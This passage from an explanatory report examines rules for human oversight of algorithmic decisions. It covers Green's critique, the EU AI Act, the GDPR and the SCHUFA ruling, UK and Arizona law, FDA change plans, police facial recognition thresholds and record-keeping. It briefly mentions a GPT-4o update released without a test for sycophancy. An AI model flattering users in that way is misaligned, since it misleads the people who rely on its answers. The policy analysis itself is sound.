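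Someone who reviews a model's outputs fits that description well. The log contains the reviewer's name and shows that they could have refused, but it may not include the manager who chose the threshold months earlier.

### Green's objection to human oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that many governments have written this problem into their rules. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He uses "human oversight" to mean case review, in which a person exercises judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. He found three approaches.

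| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to escape the rule |
| A person who keeps discretion | 14 | People often override the software in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it, and the usual remedies do not reliably help |

The usual remedies include training staff and explaining the software's output. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

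Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent because a score that never changes a sentence cannot improve sentencing, so courts would have no reason to use it.

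The rules also shift blame to lower-level staff. Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work.

#### Oversight by institutions

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in two stages before adopting it. First, the agency writes a report explaining why the use is acceptable, how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show by experiment that they can, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. Second, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar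 procedure for surveillance technology, in which city departments need the council's consent.

Green's evidence about reviewers is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors, and the later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved on the AI when they were better at the task. Some of the overrides he describes as harmful are open to dispute, because a judge who detains a defendant whom the tool would release may weigh the risk differently. Judges who treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score are much harder to defend. Green's demand that agencies test oversight before relying on it still holds, since a test would show which reviewers help.

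Gaube and colleagues cite Green and accept that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. But they keep the term "human oversight" and broaden it to include work such as retraining a model, so part of their disagreement with Green is about words. They distinguish three increasingly demanding jobs: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with the AI to get better results than either could alone. A hospital might reasonably keep a person who can only take over when the system fails, even if that person never improves a diagnosis.

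Green's proposal also has a weakness, because approval comes before adoption and a harmful change may come later. He wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm, but a city council that approved one in January might never hear about a new threshold set in June.

### Laws that reach case review

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and police face matching. The credit category exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so these duties probably would not apply to the example bank's fraud model.

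Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the list reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, those people must be able to interpret the output, override or disregard it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The list closely matches the elements of "meaningful" oversight that Green criticises. It doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the reviewers catch.

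These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

#### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for example when a contract requires the decision or the person consents. In those cases the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. As Green points out, people harmed by a decision must therefore find out about their right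 and use it themselves.

The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by dividing the work between them. In a case decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

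The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the credit agency SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR because it didn't make the final decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The ruling shifts responsibility toward the company that controls the score, since SCHUFA knew how it worked. How strongly a lender has to rely on a score is still open to argument.

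#### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to predict, for example, someone's reliability or behaviour.

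This closes the most obvious loophole, because having a reviewer approve everything without looking no longer exempts a decision from the rule. The Act doesn't define how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs for their involvement to be meaningful, but it lets ministers specify cases in regulations. The Act also relaxes the rule by allowing organisations to take most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

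#### Insurance denials in Arizona

The first draft of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have prohibited using artificial intelligence to deny a health insurance claim on medical grounds. The version that passed dropped the ban and requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. According to an official summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025), the same duty covers refusals to authorise treatment in advance and starts on 1 July 2026.

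The rule has some advantages over Article 22. Patients don't have to ask for the review, it happens before the denial, and the law specifies who must do it. The Arizona Medical Association, which proposed the bill, says in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) that the rule prevents insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker.

How much protection the law gives depends on the reviewers' workload. If an insurer's software recommends 400 denials that require review each day, and five medical directors each spend seven hours reviewing them, each denial gets just over five minutes. With one director, each would get about one minute, and the section on claims sets no minimum review time. Because approvals still need no review, the law makes denials more expensive than approvals, which gives an insurer a reason to recommend fewer denials. The law doesn't cover the earlier decision about which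 claims the software should recommend denying.

### Laws that reach maintenance decisions

The AI Act goes further than the other laws because it also covers the running of a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

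Providers have a matching duty under Article 72, called post-market monitoring, to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Each provider needs a written plan for this. The original Act required the European Commission to impose a standard template for the plan. The Digital Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility is useful because a hospital model and a hiring model fail in different ways, but it will probably make plans harder to compare.

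The two duties depend on each other. Usually only the supplier can retrain the model, but it doesn't see what happens to the hospital's patients, so monitoring works only if the hospital passes on what it learns.

#### When a change makes a new system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A new intended purpose also counts as a substantial modification.

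For systems that keep learning in use, a change needs no new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and included it in the first assessment. A provider could, for instance, describe how the model will update itself and how far its accuracy may change.

A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must still supply documents, technical access and information about known failures, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The rule closely follows the control argument, since the party that changes the system is responsible for the changed version. It could also discourage a hospital from fixing a supplier's model, because a large enough fix would make the hospital responsible for everything else in it.

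The transitional rules have the similar side effect of giving private companies a reason to put off improving old models. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

#### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, and manufacturers normally have to submit a new application before making a significant change. Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

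In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan with three parts. The first describes the changes. The second is a protocol that covers the data, the retraining method, the tests each new version must pass and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control those risks.

A company that sells software for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it twice a year. Its protocol could require each new version to find at least 95% of cases in a fresh test set and at least 90% at each hospital, with no more false alarms than before. If a version fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

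Of these rules, this one addresses maintenance decisions most clearly, because it requires the manufacturer to define a good update before seeing the results. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update, and a written protocol would have included one only if someone had thought of it. The plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. It also binds the manufacturer, so a hospital that moves its alert level within the range the manufacturer allows would generally not need the FDA's permission.

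### Which rules would have reached the police threshold

British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches after learning that the software was biased, then lowered it within weeks when forces complained that they were losing leads. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but it is useful to ask what it and the other rules would have required.

| Rule | Would it reach a change like this? |
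|---|---|
| Limits on solely automated decisions (GDPR and UK) | Probably not, because officers check each match before acting |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Only indirectly, by requiring that reviewers can interpret the output |
| Deployers' duties in Article 26 | Yes, once the police had reason to think that normal use endangered people's rights |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | Only if the new threshold affected compliance and was outside what the provider had planned |
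| A change plan like the FDA's | Yes, if the plan included the threshold |
| Britain's public sector equality duty | Yes |

Article 26 also sets rules for searching stored images for a suspect. Police need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are making a first identification from objective facts linked to the offence. They must document every use and report annually. These rules concern individual searches and their number, so a force could comply with them at either threshold.

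The duty to suspend a risky system is more relevant. A European force that had seen the British test results would have had to tell the authorities and stop using the software at the biased setting. It would then have had difficulty justifying a return to that setting to recover leads. But a force whose software was already in use before December 2027 might not have to comply until August 2030.

The rule that bound the British police was the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by not checking whether its live facial recognition software was biased. The duty applies to choosing a threshold as well as to buying a system, but it doesn't specify which threshold to choose. The AI Act doesn't specify an acceptable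 level of unequal treatment either.

Regulators can also inspect how police forces make such decisions. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, audited five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations. In August 2026 the regulator called for clear senior oversight, better records of personal information, and checks on accuracy and bias. A force that followed this advice would know more about the effects of its threshold, but would not necessarily have a record of who had changed it.

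### Keeping a record of maintenance decisions

Several proposals would fill this gap with records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It says an organisation needs to show who the reviewer was, what they could decide, what should have prompted them to intervene, and what happened when the system went wrong.

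In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight writes that most health insurers can show that somebody approved a past denial, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation that the person saw. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the reviewer made a mistake or applied a rule that has since changed. She recommends saving dated versions of everything that affects a decision. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which sells software to health plans, and gives no figures for errors prevented.

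The same idea applies to maintenance decisions. A useful record would include who changed a threshold, label guideline or model, why, and what effect they later measured. At the example bank, a record of lowering the threshold could look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Flag the middle score band as well as the high one |
| Decided by | Fraud manager, within limits set by the board |
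| Reason | Expected daily cost falls from 8,400 to 5,100 |
| Main assumption | A false alarm costs 10 |
| Expected effect each day | 30 more frauds caught, 270 more false alarms |
| Reverse the change if | A false alarm proves to cost more than about 22 |
| Measured effect | Due in three months, when most disputes have arrived |

A reader of this record can dispute the manager's specific judgment about how much harm a false alarm does. The record for a label guideline would list the labels annotators made under the old definition. The record for a model would include the name of the person who approved the release, which OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update omitted.

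The entry for measured effect would have been the most useful to the police, because somebody would have had to check how many of the lost matches were correct.

The logs required by the AI Act are a poor substitute. For systems that identify people from a distance, Article 12 requires logs to record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the images that produced a match and the people who verified it. It does not require them to record the threshold or the person who set it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, given that inspectors reported on the police searches more than a year after the threshold changed.

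#### Slower repairs

Some faults need fixing before there is time to complete a record. If a gang finds a weakness and the example bank loses 200 on each of 50 extra frauds a day, waiting two days for approval costs it 20,000. Engineers who can write an emergency rule in ten minutes shouldn't have to hold a meeting first. One compromise, modelled on the AI Act's 48-hour period for authorising police searches, is for staff to act at once and complete the record within two days. Someone then has to review the emergency change and decide whether to keep it, or temporary rules will accumulate, as they did at the companies in the Berkeley interviews.

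Writing a separate record for every update is impractical when a team retrains its model often. If a team retrains every day and each record takes half an hour, it spends about 180 hours a year on records, or nearly five working weeks. A team that retrains hourly could not keep up. A better approach is to write one careful record for the retraining procedure, including the tests that a new version must pass, and have software log each version. The FDA's change plans work this way.

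#### Paperwork without scrutiny

A more serious objection is that organisations will produce the records and nobody will read them. Another form would probably not have helped Essex Police, which justified its borrowed threshold in a written assessment, or the many forces that could not show they had done the audits already required of them.

Independent review makes a record harder to fake. An auditor could select a few threshold changes at random each year, ask for the evidence behind each one and compare the expected effect with the measured one. The auditor would then notice a manager whose forecasts are always right or whose measurements are always missing. This takes much less work than reviewing thousands of individual outputs, because one threshold change can affect every case for months.

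Records can also create a new moral crumple zone, because an engineer whom the log names for typing in a new threshold may take the blame for a manager's decision. The record should therefore name the person who had the authority to decide and show what information that person had. People who expect blame may also avoid making changes, and an old threshold can do as much harm as a new one. An organisation could discourage this by requiring a dated decision to keep a threshold as well as to change it.

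Privacy and the need for secrecy also limit how much operators can record and publish. To reconstruct every past decision, an insurer has to keep more medical data for longer, which increases the damage if someone steals it. A bank that published its thresholds would help criminals stay below them. For most systems, it would be enough to give regulators and courts the full record and publish a summary of the error rates. The Home Office's refusal to tell journalists the current police threshold is harder to defend on these grounds, because a suspect caught on CCTV can't easily change his face to avoid a match.
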